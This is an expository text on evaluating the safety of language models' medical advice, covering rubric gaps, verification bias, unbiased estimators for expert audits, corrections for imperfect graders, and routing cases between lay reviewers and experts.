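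### Judging possible advice in advance

Most HealthBench criteria describe what a good answer includes. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) also listed bad advice that a model might give. They argue that experts who review samples of answers cannot systematically find rare but severe failures, so they had physicians judge possible recommendations before any model was graded.

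The benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers asked eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations in each case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. Merging duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. A panel of 29 physicians, including 23 specialists, rated these suggestions, with three physicians working independently on each case.

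The researchers used a nine-point scale. A score of 7 to 9 means a doctor should take the action and omitting it could cause harm. A score of 1 to 3 means taking it could cause harm, and 4 to 6 means the balance is uncertain. The ends of the scale stand for severe harm, but the researchers counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians did.

Among the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, the three scores were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That agreement is high, but two points can separate mild from severe harm, and the figure excludes the uncertain actions, where physicians might differ most.

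A list like this lets graders count omissions, which most of the experiments with planted errors did not allow. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some of these omissions may result from strict grading, since the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

A harmful recommendation does not lower a model's score if it matches nothing on the list. An answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose can earn half credit, so an overdose might lower the score only a little unless the list includes it as a separate action.

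### What a rubric can pass on to a non-expert

A student who knows no pharmacology can check a paracetamol dose using a physician's criteria, but the wording of the criteria affects how likely the student is to make a mistake. If the criterion is "exceeds 4,000 mg a day", the student has to convert tablets and hours into milligrams. Wording it as "allows more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours" makes mistakes less likely.

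Farrow and colleagues provide indirect evidence that specific criteria can make up for a grader's lack of knowledge. They asked three language models of differing ability to score pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. With general criteria, such as factual accuracy, success depended heavily on which model did the grading. With criteria that spelled out the expected facts, the gap between the models narrowed. People without medical training may benefit in the same way, but the study tested only models. HealthBench, Shah and colleagues' study and NOHARM also rely on language models to apply the criteria, so their results cannot show how accurately a student would apply them.

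The same researchers tested what happens when an error is not on the list. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used another model to plant one error at a time in the answers. GPT-4.1 graded both versions against HealthBench's criteria. The faulty version scored lower in 31% of 1,921 pairs, the same in 58% and higher in 11%. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the planted errors judged that about 80% could change a diagnosis or treatment.

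The researchers also had three language models judge whether any of the question-specific criteria concerned the planted error.

| Planted error | No relevant criterion | Faulty answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is needed | 24% | 73% |
| Omission | 35% | 34% |
| Wrong treatment | 45% | 61% |
| Wrong dose | 72% | 20% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 88% | 16% |
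| Invented evidence | 95% | 19% |

A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will easily think to include whether the answer recommends urgent care, but nobody can list every number a model might get wrong or every study it might invent. A human grader might notice an absurd dose that no criterion mentions, but the list would still have the same gaps.

Questions with longer lists of criteria produced fewer tied scores, but the extra differences favoured the faulty answer about as often as the sound one. General warnings were not enough either. The researchers added a line for each type of error, such as recommending the right treatment at the wrong dose, but these lines did not include the correct dose. With them, GPT-4.1 caught 31% of the wrong doses and 2% of the omissions. It caught 91% of the invented evidence, but when the researchers substituted 30 real studies published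 after 2024, it called 29 of them invented.

Suppose a model's reply to the woman with flu gives the correct paracetamol limit, warns about cold remedies and then tells her to finish antibiotics left over from last winter. Antibiotics do not treat flu, but a student with a two-line rubric would give the reply full marks. An open question at the end of the form, such as "Does anything else here seem wrong or surprising?", would let the student report a problem, but only if they suspected one.

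Only an expert can reliably look for errors that the rubric does not cover. In a random audit, the physician should read the answer before seeing the rubric, to avoid looking only for what it lists. If the physician finds an error such as the advice about antibiotics, a line about it can be added to the rubric, and students can recheck earlier answers to the same question against that line.

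## What statistical theory says about which answers to check

A physician looking for errors that no rubric covers can read only some of the answers, so the evaluator has to choose which. The best choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to find faulty answers so that someone can correct them, or to measure how common they are, for instance to compare two models. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) treats these as separate mathematical problems, with search aiming to find many targets and surveying aiming to leave little uncertainty about how many there are.

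In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. A lay reviewer first reads all of them and flags half of the faulty answers and 5% of the sound ones. That makes 95 flags, 50 of them correct, so a flagged answer has a 53% chance of being faulty. The other 50 faulty answers are among the 905 unflagged ones, so an unflagged answer has a 5.5% chance of being faulty. The evaluator can pay for 200 expert checks, and the example assumes for now that the expert makes no mistakes.

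### Finding errors and counting them

If the expert checks 200 answers at random, about 20 will be faulty. If the expert instead checks all 95 flagged answers and 105 of the others, about 56 will be faulty, 50 among the flagged answers and about six among the others. The first pass also costs money, but even if it costs as much as 50 expert checks, spending that money on a larger random audit would raise the audit's total only from 20 to 25.

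Garnett and colleagues show that a searcher with one check left should pick the answer most likely to be faulty. With more checks left, starting with a different answer can find more errors on average. Suppose two unflagged answers repeat the same paracetamol timetable, so that both are right or both are wrong, with a 40% chance that they are wrong. A third answer, on another subject, has a 53% chance of being faulty. An expert with two checks who starts with the third answer will find 0.93 errors on average. An expert who starts with one of the paracetamol answers, then checks the other if the first is wrong or the third answer if it is right, will find 1.12. A model that gives many patients the same bad advice creates clusters like this.

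Checking only the flagged answers is a bad way to count errors. The expert would confirm 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and the evaluator would report an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%.

Adding the 105 unflagged answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Among the 200 checked answers, 28% are faulty, which is far above the overall error rate because the expert read so many flagged ones. The lay reviewer's sensitivity also appears to be about 90% (50 of the 56 known errors) instead of the true 50%.

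Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 people with a normal scan do. The biopsies find 50 cancers among those with abnormal scans and five among those with normal scans, so the scan appears to catch 91% of cancers. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among people with normal scans, which lowers the scan's sensitivity to 57%.

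The same correction works for the 105 unflagged answers. Each represents 8.6 answers, so six errors among them represent about 50. The estimated error rate therefore depends heavily on a few errors. By chance, the expert could easily find three errors instead of six, which would give a rate of 7.6%, or nine, which would give 12.8%.

In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a sensitivity of 100% on this basis, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

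Tax authorities have the same two aims. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pursued them separately. The IRS audited about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also audited suspicious returns to collect the money owed, but did not use those audits in the estimate.

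The researchers used past audit data to test whether one set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and estimate the total underpayment. When they always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, they collected plenty of money but got badly biased estimates of the total. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Giving every return a known chance of selection did guarantee one, but the estimate was less precise.

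### An unbiased estimate from uneven checks

The way to use known chances for grading is set out by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. Score an answer 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Every answer has a first-pass score, and some also have an expert grade. The evaluator decides in advance how likely each answer is to get an expert check, then calculates this value for every answer:

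first-pass score + (expert grade − first-pass score) ÷ chance of a check

For an answer that the expert did not check, the second part is zero, so the value is the first-pass score. The estimated error rate is the average of these values over all the answers, checked or not.

Suppose the expert has a 20% chance of checking each answer, and the lay reviewer flags one by mistake. That answer has an 80% chance of going unchecked, in which case its value is 1. If the expert checks it, the expert grades it 0 and its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4. A value of −4 is not a meaningful grade for a single answer, but the average over many draws is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, which is the expert's grade.

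The same thing happens with any answer and any chance above zero. If the chance is π, the correction (expert grade − first-pass score) ÷ π appears in a share π of draws, so on average it adds exactly the difference between the two scores:

first-pass score + π × (expert grade − first-pass score) ÷ π = expert grade

The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average) even if the first pass is poor. A poor first pass only makes the estimate vary more from one draw to the next.

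The argument fails for any answer that the expert has no chance of checking. If the expert reads only flagged answers, each error that the lay reviewer missed keeps its first-pass score of 0, however often the evaluator repeats the exercise. The estimate then omits the 50 missed errors and is 5% again.

Giving each unflagged answer even a very small chance of being checked removes the bias, but a chance that small makes the estimate vary widely. If the expert reads every flagged answer and each unflagged one has a 1% chance of being checked, the expert will read about nine unflagged answers. About 60% of the time, none of those will be faulty and the estimate will be 5%. If one is faulty, it will count as 100 errors and the estimate will rise to 15%. Henderson and colleagues provide for a minimum chance of selection to limit this variation.

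### How often to check each answer

Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out which checking rates give the most precise estimate for a given budget. They assume a large supply of answers, so the evaluator can choose both how many to put through the first pass and how many to send to the expert.

Under their rule, the checking rate for a given kind of answer should be proportional to the square root of the first-pass score's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1, at which every answer of that kind is checked. The expected squared error is the average of (expert grade − first-pass score)² for those answers.

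The square root comes from balancing cost against uncertainty. If an answer has an expected squared error u and a checking rate π, the expected cost of checking it is proportional to π, and its contribution to the uncertainty is proportional to u ÷ π. Spending slightly more on checks reduces that contribution at a rate proportional to u ÷ π². The budget is best spent when this rate is the same for every kind of answer, because otherwise the evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by moving checks from one kind to another. This means π² is proportional to u, so the checking rate is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

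Suppose an expert check costs 20 times as much as a first pass. If the first-pass score is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, it is wrong for 95 of the 1,000 answers (50 missed errors and 45 false alarms), so its average squared error is 0.095. Ignoring the reviewer and giving every answer a score of 0.1, the overall error rate, would produce a lower average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the variance of the true grades.

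The raw flags predict the expert's grade worse than having no information about individual answers would. If every answer must have the same chance of an expert check, the best policy is to drop the first pass and pay only for experts. The flags are still of some use if that chance can vary between answers. By Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula, checking every flagged answer and about 45% of the rest would save around 7%.

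It is better to turn the flags into probabilities. A flagged answer gets a score of 0.53 and an unflagged one 0.055, the actual shares that are faulty. The evaluator can estimate these shares by having the expert grade every answer in an initial batch. The expected squared error is then 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249 for flagged answers and 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.052 for unflagged ones, with an overall average of 0.0709. When no rate reaches the cap, the rule is

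checking rate = √(cost ratio ÷ (variance of grades − average squared error)) × √(expected squared error)

The cost ratio is 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, so the first square root is √(0.05 ÷ (0.09 − 0.0709)), or about 1.62. Multiplying by √0.249 gives a checking rate of 81% for flagged answers, and multiplying by √0.052 gives 37% for unflagged ones.

If experts alone graded 200 answers, the estimate would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is roughly its typical distance from the truth. To match that, the hybrid design needs about 391 answers in the first pass and 161 expert checks. The first pass costs as much as 20 expert checks, so the hybrid design costs about as much as 181 expert checks instead of 200, a saving of 10%.

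That is a small gain for the work of organising two kinds of reviewer. If part-time staff earn 18 dollars an hour, general practitioners earn 130, and both spend the same time on each answer, an expert check costs only about seven times as much as a first pass. The hybrid design would then cost about 5% more than using experts alone. With this lay reviewer, it breaks even when an expert check costs about nine times as much as a first pass. Even if the first pass were free, with the same error rates, the hybrid design would save at most 28%.

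The saving depends heavily on how many faulty answers the reviewer catches in the first pass. If the reviewer flagged 90% of them and still wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, the best rates of expert checking would fall to 47% for flagged answers and 11% for unflagged ones. The evaluator would need about 459 answers in the first pass but only 72 expert checks, and would save about half the cost of using experts alone. If the reviewer instead still caught half of the faulty answers but wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound ones, the saving would be about 16%. When errors are rare, training reviewers to miss fewer of them is therefore worth more than training them to raise fewer false alarms.

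The savings depend on knowing how good the reviewer is. Suppose the evaluator believes that the reviewer catches 90% of errors and sets the checking rates at 47% and 11%, but the reviewer really catches 50%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the evaluator knows each answer's chance of being checked, but matching the precision of the 200 expert grades would cost 12% more than using experts alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn more generally that underestimating the first pass's errors does the most damage on answers where those errors are large, because the few corrections there get very large weights. Estimating the uncertainty of each answer can be harder than estimating its quality, which limited the savings in their tests on real data.

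With a fixed batch of 1,000 answers and 200 expert checks, the best design for measuring the error rate keeps the same ratio between the two checking rates but lowers both. The table compares this design with the two earlier ones, assuming that the evaluator ignores the flags in the random audit and uses the probabilities in the other two designs.

| Answers the expert checks | Errors found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
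|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 37 flagged, 163 unflagged | 28 | 1.8 points |
| 95 flagged, 105 unflagged | 56 | 2.1 points |

The design with 163 unflagged answers measures the error rate most precisely, because half of the errors are in unflagged answers. But checking every flagged answer finds twice as many errors and measures the rate as well as the random audit does. It is probably the best of the three designs for an evaluator who wants both to find errors and to measure their rate.

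### Giving more weight to dangerous errors

So far, every serious error has counted the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method works with any numerical grade, so an evaluator can instead use a severity score and estimate the average harm per answer.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers give a dose, and an error in a dose answer counts five times as much as an error in any other answer. Both groups have the same error rate and the same flag rate. An evaluator who wants to find as much harm as possible should rank answers by the chance of an error multiplied by the error's weight. Flagged dose answers come first, at 0.53 × 5 ≈ 2.6, followed by other flagged answers, at 0.53, and unflagged dose answers, at 0.28.

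With 200 checks, the expert would still read all 95 flagged answers, but would use the other 105 checks on unflagged answers about doses rather than on a mix of all unflagged answers. Those 105 checks would find about six errors either way, but all six would now concern doses. The expert would check unflagged dose answers before flagged answers on other topics only if a dose error counted nearly ten times as much as other errors.

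For measuring average harm, the order changes sooner. Giving an error five times the weight makes its squared error 25 times as large. The checking rate before any cap is proportional to the square root of that, so it becomes five times as large relative to other answers.

| Kind of answer | Best checking rate for measuring harm |
|---|---|
| Dose, flagged | 100% |
| Dose, unflagged | 59% |
| Other, flagged | 26% |
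| Other, unflagged | 12% |

An expert would check an unflagged answer that gives a dose more than twice as often as a flagged answer that doesn't. During the first pass, a lay reviewer could mark the answers that give a dose.

The weights are medical and moral judgements, and physicians disagree about them. One dose error also gives the same score as five lesser errors, so it would be sensible to report the number of dose errors separately.

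The tax audits are a useful comparison because the money at stake corresponds to severity. Methods that collected more money tended to audit people with high incomes and picked fewer returns that needed no correction. Henderson and colleagues also tried methods that favoured returns whose underpayment was hard to predict, but these selected even more high earners without collecting more money. High stakes and high uncertainty are good reasons to check an answer when measuring harm, but an uncertain answer may not contain an error.

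### When the expert misses errors too

All these results treat the expert's grade as the truth. The estimate is therefore unbiased only for the error rate the expert would report after reading every answer. If 10% of answers are wrong and the expert catches 60% of those with no false alarms, that rate is 6%. More checks make the estimate more precise, but it will converge on 6%.

Epidemiologists have long had a correction for this problem, because screening tests also miss some cases and wrongly flag some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The reported error rate has two parts, the faulty answers that the reviewer catches and the sound ones that the reviewer wrongly marks as faulty:

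reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the expert, this is (0.06 + 1 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 1 − 1) = 0.10, the correct figure. If the expert checked answers at unequal rates, the evaluator should first work out the overall rate the expert would report and then apply this correction.

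The formula also works for the lay reviewer's flags, giving (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10. The raw flag rate of 9.5% was close to this only because the 50 missed errors and 45 false alarms happened to nearly cancel out. If 2% of answers were faulty, the same reviewer would flag 5.9% of all answers, and if 30% were faulty, the reviewer would flag 18.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader generally pushes low rates up and high rates down in this way. Raw flag rates therefore make good and bad models look more alike than they are.

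The correction depends on accurate estimates of how often the expert catches errors and how often the expert marks sound answers as wrong. If the expert reports errors in 6% of answers and catches 80% of errors, the true rate is 7.5%, but if the expert catches only 30%, it is 20%. Experiments have measured detection rates across that whole range. When errors are rare, small mistakes about the false-alarm rate also matter. If the true error rate is 10%, an expert who catches 60% of errors but wrongly marks 2% of sound answers would report 7.8%. An evaluator who assumed no false alarms would correct this to 13%.

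*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes very unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the total a reviewer would get by guessing. The trainee doctors in Zhou and colleagues' experiment typically had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 86%. Dividing by 0.26 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.12 makes any error in the reported rate about eight times as large. At a true rate of 10%, such a trainee would report 15.2%. If the evaluator believed that the trainee's specificity was 84% instead of 86%, the corrected rate would be −8%.

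Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Without that false positive, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%. The 2.4% estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

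The same difficulty arises with automated graders. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated grader that flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so no correction of its flag rate could recover those errors.

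If an expert has graded some of the same answers, there are better ways to use a lay reviewer's flags. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare Rogan and Gladen's correction with prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that includes Angelopoulos and colleagues' estimator. They prove that the prediction-powered estimate varies less than the corrected one in large samples, and show that it does best when it uses probabilities instead of raw labels.

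The difference is large in the invented example. Suppose an expert who makes no mistakes checks a random 200 of the 1,000 answers. Their formulas give a standard error of 4.7 points for Rogan and Gladen's correction if the evaluator uses the expert's grades only to estimate the lay reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The standard error is 2.1 points if the evaluator ignores the lay reviewer and uses only the expert's 200 grades, and 1.9 points for the estimate based on probabilities.

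An advantage of Rogan and Gladen's correction is that it can carry over to a new batch with a different error rate. Suppose a new version of the model gives faulty answers 4% of the time, and the lay reviewer is as good as before. The reviewer flags 6.8% of the new answers, and the formula turns this into the correct 4%. Reusing the old probabilities that a flagged or unflagged answer is faulty (0.53 and 0.055) would give 8.7%, because those probabilities depended on how common errors were in the old batch. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason.

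The advantage disappears if the reviewer's sensitivity or specificity also changes. For example, a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot. If reviewers do miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a correction based on sensitivity measured on a test set with many errors will adjust the reported rate by too little.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the answers used to test a reviewer between sound and faulty ones. When most answers are sound, uncertainty about specificity affects the result more than uncertainty about sensitivity. For the lay reviewer in the example, the best test set would have about four sound answers for every faulty one.

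The correction changes the estimated rate but does not find the missed errors. An expert who catches 60% of errors would find about 34 of the 56 faulty answers in the mixed design and miss the other 22, even if the evaluator then reported the right overall rate.

### Estimating reviewers' error rates without an answer key

Rogan and Gladen's correction requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and measuring these normally requires answers whose faults are already known. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) show how to estimate both from the reviewers' verdicts alone. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record a patient's history differently and nobody knows the right version.

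The method is iterative. The evaluator can start by treating the majority verdict on each answer as correct and measuring every reviewer's sensitivity and specificity against it. The evaluator then uses these figures and the estimated share of faulty answers to calculate the probability that each answer is faulty, which gives a reliable reviewer's flag more weight than a careless reviewer's. The evaluator measures the reviewers again using these probabilities and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

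Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case that shows how far the result can depart from a majority vote. In terms of faulty answers, suppose 20% of answers are faulty and three reviewers have these abilities:

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 60% | Faulty |
| Second | 65% | 70% | Faulty |
| Third | 90% | 80% | Sound |

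If the answer is faulty, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% of answers that are faulty gives 0.00975. If it is sound, the probability is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the 80% that are sound gives 0.0768. The probability that the answer is faulty is therefore 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three reviewers marked it as faulty. It is this low because faulty answers are uncommon, the first two reviewers raise many false alarms, and the third rarely misses an error.

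An evaluator can use the pattern of agreement among reviewers to estimate how accurate each one is, without knowing any of the correct verdicts. Three reviewers can give eight combinations of verdicts on an answer, and the shares of answers with each combination provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of faulty answers and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. If the reviewers do better than chance, the evaluator can solve for all seven.

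This works only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. Once we know whether an answer is faulty, one reviewer's verdict must not help us predict another's. We could multiply the three chances in the example above only because we assumed this. A fluent mistake that fools everyone breaks the assumption, and the verdicts may not show that this has happened.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty. Fifty contain obvious errors, and each of three lay reviewers independently catches 90% of them. The other 50 contain fluent errors that the reviewers cannot tell from sound advice, so they flag these answers 5% of the time, as often as they flag sound ones. The verdicts will look the same as if only 50 answers were faulty and each reviewer caught 90% of them. Dawid and Skene's method will therefore estimate that 5% of answers are faulty and that each reviewer catches 90% of the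 faulty ones, when the true figures are 10% and about 48%.

Recruiting more reviewers of the same kind only makes the wrong figures more precise. The method also assigns extreme probabilities to individual answers. If all three reviewers pass an answer, it estimates the chance of an error at about one in 16,000. The true chance is about one in 19, because almost all of the fluent errors that nobody flagged are in this group.

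In practice, reviewers' mistakes often overlap without being identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items, and their mistakes were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a small example in which two of three judges share their mistakes. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label, even when given each judge's true accuracy, because it counts the pair's agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

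Medical tests share errors for similar reasons. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, several tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all work less well in mild cases. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people. When some tests shared errors, assuming independence biased the estimates of the tests' accuracy. Treating one imperfect test as a perfect reference also gave large biases. An evaluator who takes one fallible physician's grades as the truth makes a similar mistake.

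Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors, even when it is unclear whether there are any, because these models lose very little precision. They should help when some reviewers resemble one another and others do not. In the example with 50 fluent errors, though, a more flexible model cannot detect the shared errors, because the verdicts look just like those of independent reviewers.

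The evaluator needs information from outside the group. Planting fluent errors among the answers would show directly that the reviewers miss them. An expert could also check answers that all three reviewers passed. In the example, the expert would find about five errors in 100 such answers, while Dawid and Skene's method predicts practically none, so finding even one or two would be a strong sign that the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This works only if the expert can spot fluent errors, which may mean looking up the dose or guideline instead of judging the answer by reading it.

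## Tests of sending selected cases to experts

An evaluator can use several signals to decide which answers an expert should read. The table shows how five of them apply to the flu reply and similar answers.

| Signal | Case it would send to an expert | Faulty answer it could leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | A student notices that the reply allows six doses a day | The dose is right, but nobody notices the missing warning about cold remedies |
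| Disagreement | One of three students flags the reply | All three students pass it |
| The reviewer's own doubt | A student passes the reply but ticks "unsure" | The reply convinces the student |
| Predicted difficulty | The question is full of abbreviations | A simply worded answer gives the wrong dose |
| Clinical risk | The answer gives a dose | The answer tells someone with a dangerous headache to rest |

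Researchers have tested most of these signals, though mainly on tasks simpler than grading medical prose.

### Asking the crowd first

Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, studied citation screening, an early step in a systematic review of medical research. Experts read thousands of abstracts to find the studies, typically about 5%, that meet the review's criteria. Missing a relevant study is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, just as passing a dangerous clinical answer is worse than flagging a safe one.

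The researchers used four reviews with 1,664 to 8,071 abstracts each, of which 2.3% to 14.5% were relevant. Each abstract had one decision from an expert and five from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had answered questions that together made up the review's criteria. The researchers then replayed the screening with an algorithm that started with the crowd's labels for 100 random abstracts and bought further labels step by step. A crowd label cost 1 unit and an expert label 100, since a crowd worker might earn $1.50 an hour and a physician $150. Missing a relevant study counted as ten errors, and including an irrelevant study counted as one.

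The algorithm could buy five crowd labels for an unread abstract, or an expert label for one the crowd had already judged. It chose in five steps:

1. It trained a classifier on the labels bought so far and used the words in each unread abstract to estimate the chance that it was relevant.
2. It compared crowd and expert labels on abstracts that had both, to estimate how often workers recognised relevant and irrelevant studies. From this and the five votes, it calculated the chance that each abstract the crowd had judged was relevant.
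3. It added up the expected loss, which for each abstract is the chance that its current label is wrong multiplied by the cost of that error. It treated expert labels as always right.
4. For each possible purchase, it estimated how much the expected loss would fall, averaged over the labels that might come back, and divided this by the price.
5. It picked a purchase at random, giving better-value purchases a higher chance, and then started again. Because it knew these chances, it could correct for having sampled some kinds of abstract more than others.

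Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of abstracts are relevant, and that each worker recognises 70% of relevant abstracts and 80% of irrelevant ones, independently of the other workers.

| Votes for "relevant" | Chance that it is relevant | Majority label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.04% | Irrelevant | 0.004 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.4% | Irrelevant | 0.04 |
| 2 of 5 | 3.3% | Irrelevant | 0.33 |
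| 3 of 5 | 24% | Relevant | 0.76 |
| 4 of 5 | 75% | Relevant | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 97% | Relevant | 0.03 |

An expert label removes all of the expected loss, so the expert is most useful on abstracts with three votes for and two against. Spending 100 units on one of these abstracts reduces the expected loss by 0.76, or 0.0076 per unit.

At first, crowd labels are much better value. If the classifier gives an unread abstract a 5% chance of being relevant and therefore labels it irrelevant, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Five crowd votes would cut this to about 0.14, a reduction of 0.07 per unit. If the classifier later puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is only 0.01. Asking the crowd would raise it to about 0.06, because a majority vote would wrongly include nearly 6% of irrelevant abstracts. By then the money is better spent on the expert.

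Nguyen and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simpler strategies, each of which picked the abstracts for which the classifier's predictions were least certain. One used only crowd labels and another only expert labels. The third collected crowd labels first and then sent every abstract with a split vote to an expert.

The algorithm clearly did best on the two reviews the researchers had used while developing it. The crowd-only strategy improved quickly and then stalled because of label errors. Using only experts worked well in the end but was poor value on a small budget. The split-vote strategy spent too much on experts early on and was eventually left with abstracts that all five workers had judged wrongly.

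Results were more mixed on the two reviews held back for testing. On the larger one, the algorithm led until it had used about 30,000 budget units, enough for an expert to read only 300 of the 8,071 abstracts. The two strategies that used experts then caught up, and the expert-only strategy was slightly ahead for a while. On the other review, the split-vote strategy overtook the algorithm for part of the run before the two drew level. The algorithm had a clear advantage on these reviews only at small budgets, although the paper's abstract describes "consistent improvements over baseline strategies".

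When to ask an expert also depends on how much more the expert costs than a first-pass reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues reran the two development reviews with an expert label at 25 units, and the algorithm still did better than the methods they compared it with. They did not test a ratio as low as seven, which may be about right for a general practitioner. Under the algorithm's rule, that ratio would make it worthwhile to ask the expert much earlier.

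The algorithm is also poorly suited to finding errors that the whole crowd makes. In the invented example, an abstract that all five workers reject has an expected loss about 200 times smaller than one with a three-to-two vote for inclusion. That figure again assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so the algorithm is unlikely to send the abstract to an expert even if all five rejected it because they lack the same piece of knowledge.

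### Letting reviewers say they are unsure

A reviewer who can answer "I don't know" may be able to pick out cases for the expert without any algorithm. *Who Should Label What?* (Wallace, Small and colleagues, 2011) studied this with reviewers of varying experience. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reports that these reviewers could give a label or answer "uncertain". Nguyen and colleagues say the result shows that novices' awareness of their own limits can determine when to call in an expert. They also cite the study as evidence that always asking the cheaper reviewer first works well, which is why their own algorithm never sends an unread abstract straight to an expert.

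The 2011 method also used reviewers' pay as a rough measure of their skill. That may be reasonable within one hospital or research group, but it would fail for an international panel. The physicians who graded answers in Bangladesh earned far less per hour than the part-time staff Cecil and Freedman hired in their first round.

Wallace (2012) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning in Health Informatics*, that his methods cut the work of screening abstracts by more than half without missing relevant studies. That figure covers several techniques together, including better ways of training the classifier and choosing abstracts to label, so it is hard to tell how much expert time using the novices' doubts saved.

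The novices in this research were less experienced experts, and lay reviewers may be worse at knowing when they need help. Herde and colleagues note that annotators in some fields can judge their own performance reliably, but they also cite evidence, including a large crowdsourcing study, that unskilled people often fail to notice their own mistakes. Teng and colleagues' medical students also had trouble noticing their mistakes after reading misleading explanations.

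A reviewer's doubt is therefore a good reason to send an answer to an expert. If a student marks the flu reply "unsure", a physician should probably read it. If the student is sure that the reply is sound, it should still have some chance of a random audit, because confidence is a poor reason to skip expert review.

### Predicting which cases are difficult

Reviewers can vote on a case or express doubt about it only after reading it. Yang and colleagues tried to predict from the text alone which sentences in clinical trial abstracts would be too difficult for crowd workers, so that experts could label those instead. The workers had highlighted participants, interventions and outcomes for the EBM-NLP dataset.

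The researchers called a sentence difficult if the words workers highlighted matched the experts' choices poorly. They had expert labels for only about 190 abstracts, so for the other 4,741 they trained a model on the crowd's labels and used its output in place of expert labels. Where they could check this substitute, the difficulty scores based on it correlated at 0.57 to 0.71 with those based on expert labels.

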